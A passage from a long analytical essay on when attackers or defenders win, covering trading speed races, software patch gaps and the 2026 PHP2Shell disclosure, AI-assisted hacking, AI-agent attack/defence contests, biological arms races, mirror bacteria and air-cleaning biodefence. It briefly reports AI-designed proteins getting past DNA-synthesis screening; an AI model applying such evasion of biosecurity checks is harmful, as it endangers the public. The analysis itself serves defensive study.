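With five traders, the defender loses 80 per cent of the time, and with 100 it loses 99 per cent of the time. None of the attackers is faster than the defender, but they usually win because there are more of them. The defender's odds stay the same if all five traders buy equipment that makes them ten times faster. But a trader who is always slightly faster than the rest wins every race, so firms keep paying for speed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds.

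A trading firm can lose most of these races and stay in business because each loss is small. It recovers the money from ordinary investors by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices.

Cramton and colleagues measured price gaps between a share-index future in Chicago and a fund tracking the same index in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical gap's duration fell from 97 to 7 thousandths of a second, but the typical profit from exploiting one barely changed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange records from 2015 that included failed attempts. They found about one race a minute for each large company's shares, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading. The average prize was about £2, but they estimated that races were worth around $5 billion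 a year across the world's stock markets.

Cramton and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price. In these batch auctions, being 100 millionths of a second slower matters only if the news arrives in the last 100 millionths of a second, which is 0.1 per cent of the interval. If a stale offer remains, rivals have to outbid one another for it, which pushes the price towards £10.11 and returns most of the gain to the defender.

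*Discrete or continuous trading?* disputes whether investors would benefit from batch auctions. Offers can still go stale if an auction happens before traders have processed the news, and traders may widen their spreads to compensate. This objection is more about the cost of batch auctions than about whether they make tiny speed leads almost worthless, which they do without making any defender faster.

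### The patch gap

A software fix often starts the race because it helps attackers find the flaw. Anyone can compare the program before and after the fix, which narrows the search from millions of lines to the few that changed. With an open-source program such as Firefox, the change may also appear in the public code before users can install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on users' machines.

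Unlike the stock trader, a developer can often choose when the race starts and how long it lasts. In May 2026 Mozilla announced weekly updates for Firefox (Meehan 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). Mozilla had previously scheduled a main release every four weeks and one smaller update in between. A fix that entered the public code at a random moment therefore waited a week on average for the next scheduled release, and weekly updates cut that wait to three and a half days.

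More frequent updates help less against a faster attacker. If an attacker needs five days to turn a visible fix into a working attack, the attack is ready before the update 64 per cent of the time with fortnightly updates and 29 per cent with weekly ones. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, those figures rise to 93 and 86 per cent. Keeping a serious fix out of the public code until just before a release then helps more than updating weekly.

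Mozilla also withholds information that would save an attacker time. According to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), it keeps reports of fixed security flaws private until most users have received the update. Its developers normally hold back the tests for these fixes too, because such a test often contains an input that triggers the flaw. This secrecy will probably help less as AI systems get better at working out what a code change is for.

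A developer can also stagger fixes for separate protective layers, so that they don't reveal a flaw in a web page's process and an escape from its sandbox at the same time. If most users have installed the first fix before the second becomes visible, an attacker who learns of the flaws from the fixes can't combine them against those users. However, anyone who already knows about the second flaw can exploit it for longer.

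### PHP2Shell, from 2024 to October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws later called PHP2Shell could let an attacker run code on such a server without logging in. In 2024 one of PHP's developers found the first signs of the more serious flaw while fixing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

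At the time, nobody knew a practical way to exploit the flaw, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay a structural failure.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same flaw that day, and on 24 August the security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it. These reports suggest that AI-assisted searches often find the same flaws. That favours a defender who fixes flaws promptly, but PHP's fix came out 71 days after Calif's report, and an attacker with similar tools could have found the flaw in that time.

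PHP's maintainers used those weeks to give the fix privately to large web hosts and software distributors, who agreed to keep it secret until Thursday 22 October. This would have given the hosts a head start over attackers. The plan began to fail in the last week:

- On 17 October, five days before the planned release, researchers saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
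- On 20 October, screenshots of an anonymous post and of Calif's attack tool spread online, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, wrote that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details.
- Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. Copies circulated after it deleted the original, and the foundation said they sped up other people's attempts to build an attack (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).
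- That evening the PHP team announced that it would release the fix at 14:00 UTC the next day, a day early. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes its warning that it might go even earlier if details leaked or attacks began.
- Early on 21 October, before the official release, the software distributor Chainguard published packages containing the fix.

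Chainguard's decision to publish early protected its own customers, but it also let attackers study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not hold up. Either way, an embargo works only if every participant keeps to it, whereas an exchange can impose a batch auction on all its traders.

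Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday. Taking a site offline removes the target at once, but the owner loses the service until the fix is in place.

### What happened after the release

Mass scanning and attempted attacks began soon after the release. The security company GreyNoise runs decoy servers that record attacks, and some of them were deliberately vulnerable. By the evening of 28 October, they had recorded about 209,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, according to *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026). Only two had succeeded, both from one address, and the first came almost a week after the fix. A day later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) put GreyNoise's count of successful attempts at six or more.

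These figures don't measure a competent attacker's odds, since many of the attempts probably came from crude or broken tools. At least one group did much better. The security company Dream reported that suspected Chinese attackers had adapted the attack to one type of firewall, a device that filters a network's traffic, and combined it with a second flaw to gain full control. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the operation as AI-assisted.

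The same attack achieved little against ordinary websites. More than 22 million PHP installations were potentially exposed, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported on 30 October that no site running WordPress, the most popular PHP website software, had been compromised.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thought the embargo had "largely held" and that distributing the fix privately had prevented many break-ins. The PHP Foundation emphasized the leak more. The two accounts are compatible if the biggest hosts had installed the fix before the leak, which came only two days before the planned release. Whittaker also thought defenders had been lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. With an easier flaw, a day's warning might have given attackers enough time for a wave of attacks.

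By December, Irei (2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*) was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The damage was limited, but that is weak evidence of an overreaction because the emergency work may have prevented more. PHP was also still making repairs on 19 November, when it fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

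### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

PHP2Shell was unusual in starting with a flaw that almost nobody knew about. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It said the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's view that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

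Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. The rate rose from fewer than 7 a day to about 52 before the PHP2Shell leak. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but no one can tell from a count of reports how many would have happened without AI.

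On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. If the British agency is right, attackers are mostly outpacing defenders who have left known weaknesses open, although an agency can only judge the attacks it has detected. None of this evidence shows attackers dominating well-run networks.

### Organisations that update slowly

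Mozilla can send an update directly to its users' browsers, and most browsers install it with little effort from the user. PHP reaches servers through hosting companies, operating systems and devices such as firewalls, so many server owners must wait for someone else to package the fix. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, notes that large and small organisations may differ greatly in how fast they can respond.

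The official October fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later, so owners running older versions must first upgrade PHP, which may break their websites. Of 5.1 million internet addresses found running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions that the project no longer maintains. Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a fix.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will put such "trailing-edge" organisations at a greater disadvantage by making more of them worth attacking and by giving attackers a working exploit sooner after a flaw becomes public.

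Many small organisations have neglected security without suffering for it, because attackers had better targets. Suppose an attempted break-in has a 10 per cent chance of earning $50,000, or $5,000 on average. An attacker who must spend $10,000 per attempt will leave the organisation alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attempt becomes profitable even though the organisation's defences haven't changed.

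The effect of faster attacks is less obvious. The table compares a group of machines that updates quickly with one that updates slowly, on the assumption that a fixed share of the machines still exposed in each group updates each day.

| Time for half of the exposed machines to update | Exposed after 1 day | Exposed after 10 days | Exposed after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 71% | 3% | Almost none |
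| 30 days | 98% | 79% | 25% |

If attackers need one day instead of ten, the exposed share of the quick group rises from 3 to 71 per cent, while that of the slow group rises only from 79 to 98 per cent. Faster attacks therefore most affect organisations that used to update in time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that slow organisations can also no longer make themselves safe by updating as quickly as today's quick ones.

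AI can help defenders write and test fixes, but much of the delay comes from people. Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install a fix: 3 for technical analysis and 27 for approvals, trials and waiting until it can shut the system down. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the total falls only to 27.3 days. An attacker who needs nobody's approval might cut 30 days of work to 3.

Some caution about installing updates is sensible. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. An organisation that installs every update immediately reduces its risk of attack but increases the risk of breaking its own systems.

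An organisation that is slow to update its software may be able to afford other defences, such as paying a hosting company that can filter out malicious requests for all its customers at once, or disconnecting old machines from the internet. If updating were its only defence, an attacker who could always strike within a day would dominate it.

### When defenders have to keep services running

Defenders did better in a 2025 contest between AI agents. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025) describes 23 matches in which two teams each tried to break into the other's computer while protecting their own, for a total of 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

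| Measure of success | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Attackers gained a first foothold | 28.3% |
| Defenders fixed a flaw | 54.3% |
| Defenders fixed a flaw and kept the service running | 23.9% |
| Defenders also prevented every break-in | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when any successful fix counted. They lost that advantage when they also had to keep the service running, because 14 of their 25 fixes failed that requirement. The difference between the two sides was not statistically significant under that standard or the other stricter one.

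With so few attempts, the gap between 28.3 and 15.2 per cent is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for defenders to a lead of about 30 percentage points for attackers, so it doesn't show that the sides were equal. The percentages also measure different tasks, so a higher number for one side doesn't mean that it would win a direct race. And because both sides used AI agents, the contest left out the weeks that a real organisation spends waiting for human approvals.

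## Biological arms races and new diseases

A species' defences against a new predator or disease improve only because the individuals that happen to resist it leave more offspring, which usually takes many generations. Its enemies evolve too, so neither side normally stays ahead for long. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

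Prey usually have more at stake than predators. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in 1979, because a rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while a fox that loses one misses only its dinner. Natural selection should therefore act more strongly on the prey's defences than on the predator's attack, so it is surprising to find a predator that has clearly won.

### Newts and garter snakes

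Newts of the genus *Taricha*, from western North America, carry a nerve poison called tetrodotoxin in their skin. The most toxic have enough to kill at least ten people, but some common garter snakes can eat them. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) compared newts and snakes at 28 places from British Columbia to southern California.

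They measured the poison in 383 newts and used earlier tests of how much it slowed the crawl of each of 2,449 snakes. From these data they calculated how fast an average adult female snake could crawl after eating a local newt. Below 15 per cent of her normal speed, she would be helpless or dead and the newt would escape. Above 85 per cent, the poison would hardly affect her.

At 18 sites, the newts and snakes were matched closely enough for differences between individuals to affect the outcome. At the other ten, or 36 per cent of the total, the snakes could eat any local newt unharmed. The newts were not safe from the snakes at any site.

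Only four of those ten sites look like escapes from an arms race. At those four, all in California, moderately to highly toxic newts live alongside the most resistant snakes known. At the other six, the newts have little or no poison and the snakes are only slightly resistant, as their ancestors were, so the race probably never started. The four snake populations belong to two related groups, so the escape may have happened only once or twice.

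The snakes could pull ahead quickly because of how the poison works. It plugs tiny pores in nerve and muscle cells, which stops the cells from passing signals. A small change in a pore's shape keeps the poison from binding well. In one of the four populations, a change to a single amino acid, a building block of proteins, accounts for the snakes' extreme resistance.

After a jump like that, evolution does little to help the newts catch up. A newt that is 5 per cent more toxic than its neighbours gains nothing if every snake can still eat it safely. If a mutation made the snakes ten times as resistant, the newts would need nearly 50 successive increases of 5 per cent to match them, and most of those increases would give no protection against the snakes.

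The snakes' lead may be temporary. Newts elsewhere are extremely toxic, so the Californian ones have probably not reached a physical limit, and more toxic newts could arrive from other areas. Resistance also makes snakes slower, so selection could favour less resistant snakes if resistance stopped being useful. A later study, *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, again found that toxicity and resistance broadly rose and fell together along a line of sites, as they would in a continuing race. The snakes at the four sites dominate individual encounters but haven't wiped out the newts.

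### Myxoma virus in Australia

In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its European rabbits. The virus causes a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, but killed about 99.8 per cent of the European rabbits it infected. Within two years, slightly weaker strains that killed 90 to 99 per cent had become the most common in the wild, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*.

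The weaker strains spread better because mosquitoes pick up the virus from the skin of sick rabbits, and a rabbit that lives longer is bitten by more mosquitoes. If one strain leaves a rabbit infectious for 8 days and another for 20, the second can infect 2.5 times as many rabbits. If the two strains started out equally common, the second would be nearly 100 times as common as the first after five rounds of infection.

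The rabbits changed too. Suppose one rabbit in 1,000 inherits resistance that raises its chance of surviving infection from 0.2 to 20 per cent, and passes it on to all its young. If every rabbit catches the virus, resistant animals make up 9 per cent of survivors of the first epidemic and 91 per cent of survivors of the second. Real resistance built up more slowly, but the example shows how fast a very deadly disease can change its host population.

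*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that such changes need not end with the mild disease and tolerant host seen in the tapeti, although people once assumed they would, if the harm a virus does is linked to how well it spreads. As the rabbits became more resistant, a mild strain risked being cleared too soon to infect many mosquitoes. By the 1990s, some Australian strains made the immune system collapse and killed laboratory rabbits even faster than the original virus. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* interprets this as a response to the wild rabbits' resistance. Laboratory rabbits lack that resistance, so the tests show how far the virus had changed but not how many wild rabbits it was killing.

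Australia still has a great many rabbits. The virus has outpaced them at times, but it has never dominated them.

### The chytrid fungus

The amphibian chytrid fungus has done much more lasting damage. It infects the skin of frogs, toads and salamanders, and can stop their hearts by upsetting the balance of salts in their blood. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, including 90 confirmed or presumed extinct. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* suggests that the true figures are higher, because scientists have never tested most of the 8,400 known amphibian species.

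Max Lambert and colleagues disputed the estimate in 2020, arguing that its data and methods were deficient and that nobody knew how many species the fungus had affected. Scheele's group answered that its critics had considered too narrow a range of evidence. Earlier papers had raised similar doubts. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, found that scientists had confirmed the disease in only 14 per cent of the threatened or extinct species supposedly at risk from it. *Silent Springs* had warned in 2009 against overstating the role of the fungus, since habitat loss was the main cause of amphibian declines.

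Researchers often cannot prove directly that the fungus was the cause, because many frogs vanished before scientists identified it in the late 1990s. They have to infer the cause from where and how quickly a species disappeared, so the total could be quite inaccurate. In some closely observed cases, however, the fungus nearly destroyed a species. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* followed the mountain chicken, a large Caribbean frog, before, during and after the disease arrived. Dominica lost more than 85 per cent of its mountain chickens in under 18 months, and the frog almost disappeared from Montserrat.

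### Why the rabbits recovered

Even at a death rate of 99.8 per cent, a million infected rabbits leave 2,000 survivors to breed. At the same rate, a frog species that lives only in a few mountain streams might fall from 5,000 animals to ten, and a drought could kill those.

The fungus also has many other hosts. Scientists have found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they have tested, and some of these carry it with little harm. A disease with only one host runs short of victims as it kills them. If a sick animal infects three others at first, and this number falls in proportion to the population, the epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of the animals have died. But if a tolerant species keeps reinfecting a vulnerable one, so that half of the vulnerable animals die each year however rare they become, a population of 1,000 falls to about one animal after ten years.

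Rabbits can breed within months of birth, whereas many frogs take years to mature. The mountain chicken, a frog, therefore had almost no time to evolve resistance before its population on Dominica collapsed. Scheele and colleagues found signs of recovery in only 12 per cent of the species that had declined. For some of the others, the only effective defence has been captive breeding.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

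Evolution favours pathogens that spread, which is why myxoma became less deadly. Someone who deliberately releases a pathogen may want it to kill, so natural diseases are an imperfect guide to engineered ones. The greatest concern in recent biosecurity research is an organism that would have no natural counterpart.

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to create mirror organisms, warned in *Science* that such bacteria could be extremely dangerous.

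The longer *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* explains that immune systems and microbial predators mostly recognise and attack bacteria through molecules whose shapes have to fit together. These defences could often fail against mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. According to the report, it is plausible, even likely, that a sufficiently robust mirror bacterium could spread through the environment unchecked and infect people, animals and plants.

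If that is right, mirror bacteria would combine the conditions that made the chytrid fungus so destructive. They would have an enormous range of hosts, few of which would have any initial resistance and most of which would reproduce far too slowly to evolve it in time. Smallpox in the Americas, the nearest human precedent, infected only humans and left its survivors immune.

Nobody can test the central claim directly without making the organism. AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, reported one scientist's complaint that the warning included too little about how the immune system might still respond, how complicated it is for bacteria to cause disease, and how many drugs might work. These are reasonable doubts about how many infected people would die, but they are less reassuring about forests and wild animals, which nobody could treat with drugs.

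Discussion since then has mostly been about prevention. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reported growing agreement among scientists and proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by researchers and funders not to create mirror bacteria. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) distinguishes mirror organisms from individual mirror molecules, which are not a focus of concern. It adds that some scientists would draw the line earlier, at mirror ribosomes, which a mirror cell would need to make proteins.

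Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life* reported the 2024 group's view that scientists might need more than a decade to create it. Defenders can therefore still stop the attack from becoming possible, an advantage they lack against existing pathogens. They would lose that advantage permanently if one laboratory created mirror bacteria that then escaped.

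### Defences that work against any pathogen

A vaccine has to match its target, so an attacker can choose a pathogen for which none exists. But filters and ultraviolet lamps work on physical properties that pathogens share. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examined whether such defences could keep a country running until a vaccine arrived.

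In their first scenario, a lethal airborne disease doubles every 3.43 days, even under a strict lockdown. The United States has about 16 million workers who keep essential services going. Starting from one infection, the disease reaches half of them after:

3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days

The scenario assumes a vaccine is ready 130 days after detection, which would be very fast. Defences would have to lengthen the doubling time to at least 5.7 days to keep half of these workers uninfected until then.

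Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling reusable rubber respirators that filter both inhaled and exhaled air. If such a mask lets through one particle in 100 in each direction, and both an infected worker and a healthy one wear one, the healthy worker inhales only a ten-thousandth of the usual dose. *The Four Pillars* estimates that these masks provide a protection factor of roughly 100 to 1,000, though American regulators assume only 10 because masks often leak around the edges. The paper puts their price at $20 to $80 each, so buying one for each of the 16 million workers would cost between $320 million and $1.3 billion.

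The other recommendation is to clean the air in essential workplaces at 2.5 equivalent air changes an hour. One equivalent air change removes or kills as many pathogens as replacing the room's volume with clean air. At that rate, about 92 per cent of the pathogens in a well-mixed room would be gone after an hour if nobody added more.

Most ways of controlling airborne pathogens are already on sale. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) reviews their performance and cost. The most powerful is far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that hardly penetrates living skin. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of five lamps in a small room ventilated at three air changes an hour, with bacteria sprayed in continuously. The lamps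 cut the number of live airborne bacteria by 98.4 per cent. Achieving the same reduction with ventilation alone would have required another 184 air changes an hour.

| Method | Equivalent air changes an hour | Approximate purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| Box fan with four filters taped to it | 15 in a room 15 feet square | Under $100 |
| Glycol vapour, as used in stage fog | 9–29 | Under $300 for 600 square feet |
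| Conventional ultraviolet light near the ceiling | 24 in hospital rooms | $900–1,600 a fixture |
| Far-UVC, near the stricter international exposure limit | 35 with five lamps | $500–2,500 a lamp |
| Far-UVC, within the higher American limit | 184 with five lamps | $500–2,500 a lamp |

The lamp prices come from *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, part of a dispute over whether lamps or filters are cheaper. Lerner and colleagues estimate a much higher cost for far-UVC, $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 1,000 square feet. The tests used different rooms and microbes, so small differences in the table mean little.

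In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) tested far-UVC in a room where staff were emptying mouse cages, which released a mouse virus that is harmless to humans into the air. Four lamps reduced the infectious virus by 99.8 per cent. By a simple calculation, this is equivalent to 14,800 air changes an hour, but the researchers considered 1,500 to 3,000 more realistic because the room's air mixed badly. Even that was far more than their laboratory tests of the same virus had predicted, and they could not fully explain why.

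The best evidence on whether ultraviolet light reduces infections, rather than only cleaning the air, comes from older lamps. Eadie and colleagues cite a hospital experiment in which 35 per cent of guinea pigs caught tuberculosis from patients when the lamps were not used, compared with 9.5 per cent when they were. Far-UVC also produces ozone, and Lerner and colleagues found only one study of long-term human exposure to far-UVC, which followed six eye doctors for a year. They therefore recommend conventional lamps near the ceiling for most high-ceilinged rooms where people spend all day, and far-UVC for places that people visit briefly.

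RAND's conclusion that physical defences are plausible depends on the government acting quickly and the public complying fully, which few countries managed during Covid-19. The conclusion is also weaker for the most extreme scenario, a pathogen that multiplies in the environment, as mirror bacteria might. People would then need sealed shelters with filtered air, and full protective suits to go outside. For now, Patel and colleagues recommend only building and testing prototypes of these shelters.

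### Whether AI favours biological attack or defence

Most assessments find that attackers already have the advantage in biology. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarises a RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues that identified five broad differences between attackers and defenders. Four favour the attacker: pathogens spread faster than anyone can make vaccines, attacks cost less than defences, attackers can choose among many pathogens, and attackers can fail repeatedly while defenders must stop every attack. The fifth, better access to money, equipment and knowledge, favours the defender, but AI could erode it.

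This ranking mostly applies to defences that target one pathogen at a time. A respirator costs the same whichever pathogen an attacker chooses, and a single infection need not become a pandemic if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the view that attackers have the advantage and that AI may increase it, but cites only one study.

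The evidence on AI is more limited. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that AI gives its users extra ability, but mainly in digital tasks rather than physical ones. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, though this obstacle could shrink as laboratories automate more of their work.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), researchers showed in late 2025 that AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past most of these programs. The researchers had worked with the software's developers, who improved it before the results came out. The commission also expects AI to help defenders spot unusual patterns of disease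 and develop treatments faster.

Some commentators think defenders could gain the advantage. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology but thinks future technology could shift it towards defence. *The Defender's Advantage* puts the chance that well-funded and well-governed synthetic biology favours defenders at about 76 per cent. It argues that defenders can use the same system for detecting new pathogens and making treatments against every future threat, while attackers have to start each plot from scratch. The argument is sound for design and manufacturing, but attackers can also reuse tools and experience, and treatments still have to reach people in time.

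Designing vaccines faster would save little time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Instant design would have saved at most two days out of 11 months. AI could shorten the rest by improving trials and factories, but people's immune systems would still take weeks to respond to a vaccine. Air cleaners already running in schools and offices could reduce infections before anyone noticed the outbreak.

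## What separates the cases

Seven differences explain most of the results in the eight cases, and such differences can matter more than the size of the attacker's lead. For example, a respirator filters out almost any airborne pathogen, while a vaccine stops only the ones it matches.

The table applies the seven conditions to thirteen contests from those cases. "Yes" always favours the defender, and a dash means the condition doesn't apply. Some entries are judgements that a specialist could dispute. The table omits Peru because Atahualpa took so few precautions that his defeat shows little about what a competent defender could have done.

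| Contest | Attacker's lead | Outcome | Defender can cover every point | Attacker's cost rises faster than defender's | Attacker must succeed everywhere | Defender can see every kind of attack | Defender survives and can adapt | Extra skill stops helping the attacker | Defender can use the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War for Kuwait, 1991 | Skill, weapons | Attacker dominates | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
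| Control of Iraq after 2003 (insurgents defending) | Skill, weapons | Neither dominates | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No |
| First strike on a large, alert nuclear force | Accuracy, sensors | Attacker does not dominate | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only before the strike | Partly | Partly |
| Missile defence against a large arsenal | Numbers | Attacker dominates | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
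| Chess, program against person | Skill, speed | Attacker dominates | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Go, adversary against KataGo | One trick | Attacker outpaces | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 128-bit secret key | Computing power | Defender dominates | Yes | Yes | No | So far | No | Yes | No |
| RSA against a large quantum computer | New algorithm | Attacker dominates | No | No | No | Yes | Only by leaving RSA | No | No |
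| Interactive proof | Unlimited computing | Defender dominates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | — | Yes | No |
| Flaws in Firefox | Speed, thoroughness | Not settled | Perhaps | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Slow updates as the only defence | Speed | Attacker dominates | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Rabbits and myxoma | Deadliness | Attacker outpaces | No | — | Yes | — | Yes | — | No |
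| Worst-hit frogs and chytrid | Deadliness, many hosts | Attacker dominates | No | — | Yes | — | No | — | No |

### Coverage and cost

Comparing a formally verified software library with Firefox shows the difference in coverage most clearly. AI models have searched both kinds of program for similar flaws. A proof shows that the library cannot crash on any input up to a size limit, so a more capable attacker gains nothing by trying more inputs within that limit. Mozilla, by contrast, has to find Firefox's flaws one at a time.

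Searching can still achieve full coverage under some conditions, which Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, set out. Suppose there is a fixed list of N possible attacks. In each round of testing, the defender has at least a chance ε of discovering any attack that still works. Every fix succeeds, and no later change undoes it. After t rounds, the chance that at least one attack still works is at most:

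N × (1 − ε)^t

With 10,000 attacks and a 5 per cent chance of discovering each one per round, 270 rounds are enough for 99 per cent confidence that none remains undiscovered. With a million attacks, 360 rounds are enough.

The result changes if the list keeps growing, for example because a program accepts ever longer inputs. The defender may then fix each attack eventually but always have at least one still open, which is enough for an attacker who needs only one way in.

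Comparing a secret-key cipher with RSA, when the attacker has a large quantum computer, isolates the effect of how much work a defense adds for each side. A longer secret key adds little work for its users and can make the attack infeasible. A longer RSA key slows both sides about equally, so RSA's users can't gain an advantage over the attacker by lengthening it.

### Succeeding once or everywhere

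A nuclear first strike must succeed against every target, but an attacker using the same weapons against a missile defence needs to get through only once.

Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a formula for how heavy this burden is. In their model, whichever side commits more to a point wins it, and each side must keep to its budget only on average. A defender with budget X must hold all n points against an attacker with budget Y. If both play as well as possible, the defender's chance of success is:

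X / (2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY / (2X) otherwise

A defender that must hold all n points is as likely to succeed as if it held one point and the attacker's budget were n times as large. With equal budgets, the defender holds one point half the time but all ten points only 5 per cent of the time. To hold all ten with 95 per cent probability, it needs 100 times the attacker's budget. The attacker's best plan is to spend its whole budget on one point chosen at random, while the defender must give every point the same amount.

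In Clark and Konrad's model in *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007), the defender's payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, even if defence is easier on every one. Defenders in the model sometimes surrender without a fight.

When the attacker is the side that must win everywhere, these results favour the defender. But an attacker with enough resources can still win, unless it can't find some of its targets.

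### Attacks the defender cannot see

SIKE and ML-KEM both entered NIST's competition for post-quantum encryption. SIKE's designers missed a shortcut for breaking it, while nobody has found a practical one for ML-KEM. The comparison is imperfect because the two schemes use different mathematics, but it shows how much one overlooked attack can matter.

Majumdar and Chavan's guarantee also depends on this condition. If the defender's tests cannot discover one of the 10,000 attacks, that attack remains after 270 rounds, and more rounds won't remove it. A more capable attacker might find such attacks often or hardly ever. Mozilla's experience suggests that stronger models have so far mostly found more flaws of familiar kinds.

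### Time to adapt, skill ceilings and shared tools

Rabbits and the worst-hit frogs each faced a new disease to which they had little resistance, but only the rabbits had enough time and survivors to evolve more. Another difference is that the chytrid fungus that infected the frogs could persist in tolerant species.

The value of adapting depends on how bad the first loss is. Majumdar and Chavan found in numerical experiments that faster repair can shorten a break-in without making one less likely. This helps a company that can restore its files, but not a country that has lost its capital in a nuclear attack.

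The skill ceiling can change the result even when the players stay the same. A careful child can force a draw against a computer every time at noughts and crosses, but will lose to the same computer nearly every time at chess, because chess leaves the computer far more room to use its skill.

Mozilla and a small organisation may face attackers with the same AI tools. Mozilla can use similar tools to find and fix flaws first. The small organisation benefits much less from them because it is slow to update, and most of that delay comes from approvals and trials. A defender does not always need to share the attacker's capability, though, as secret keys and interactive proofs show.

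### Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model
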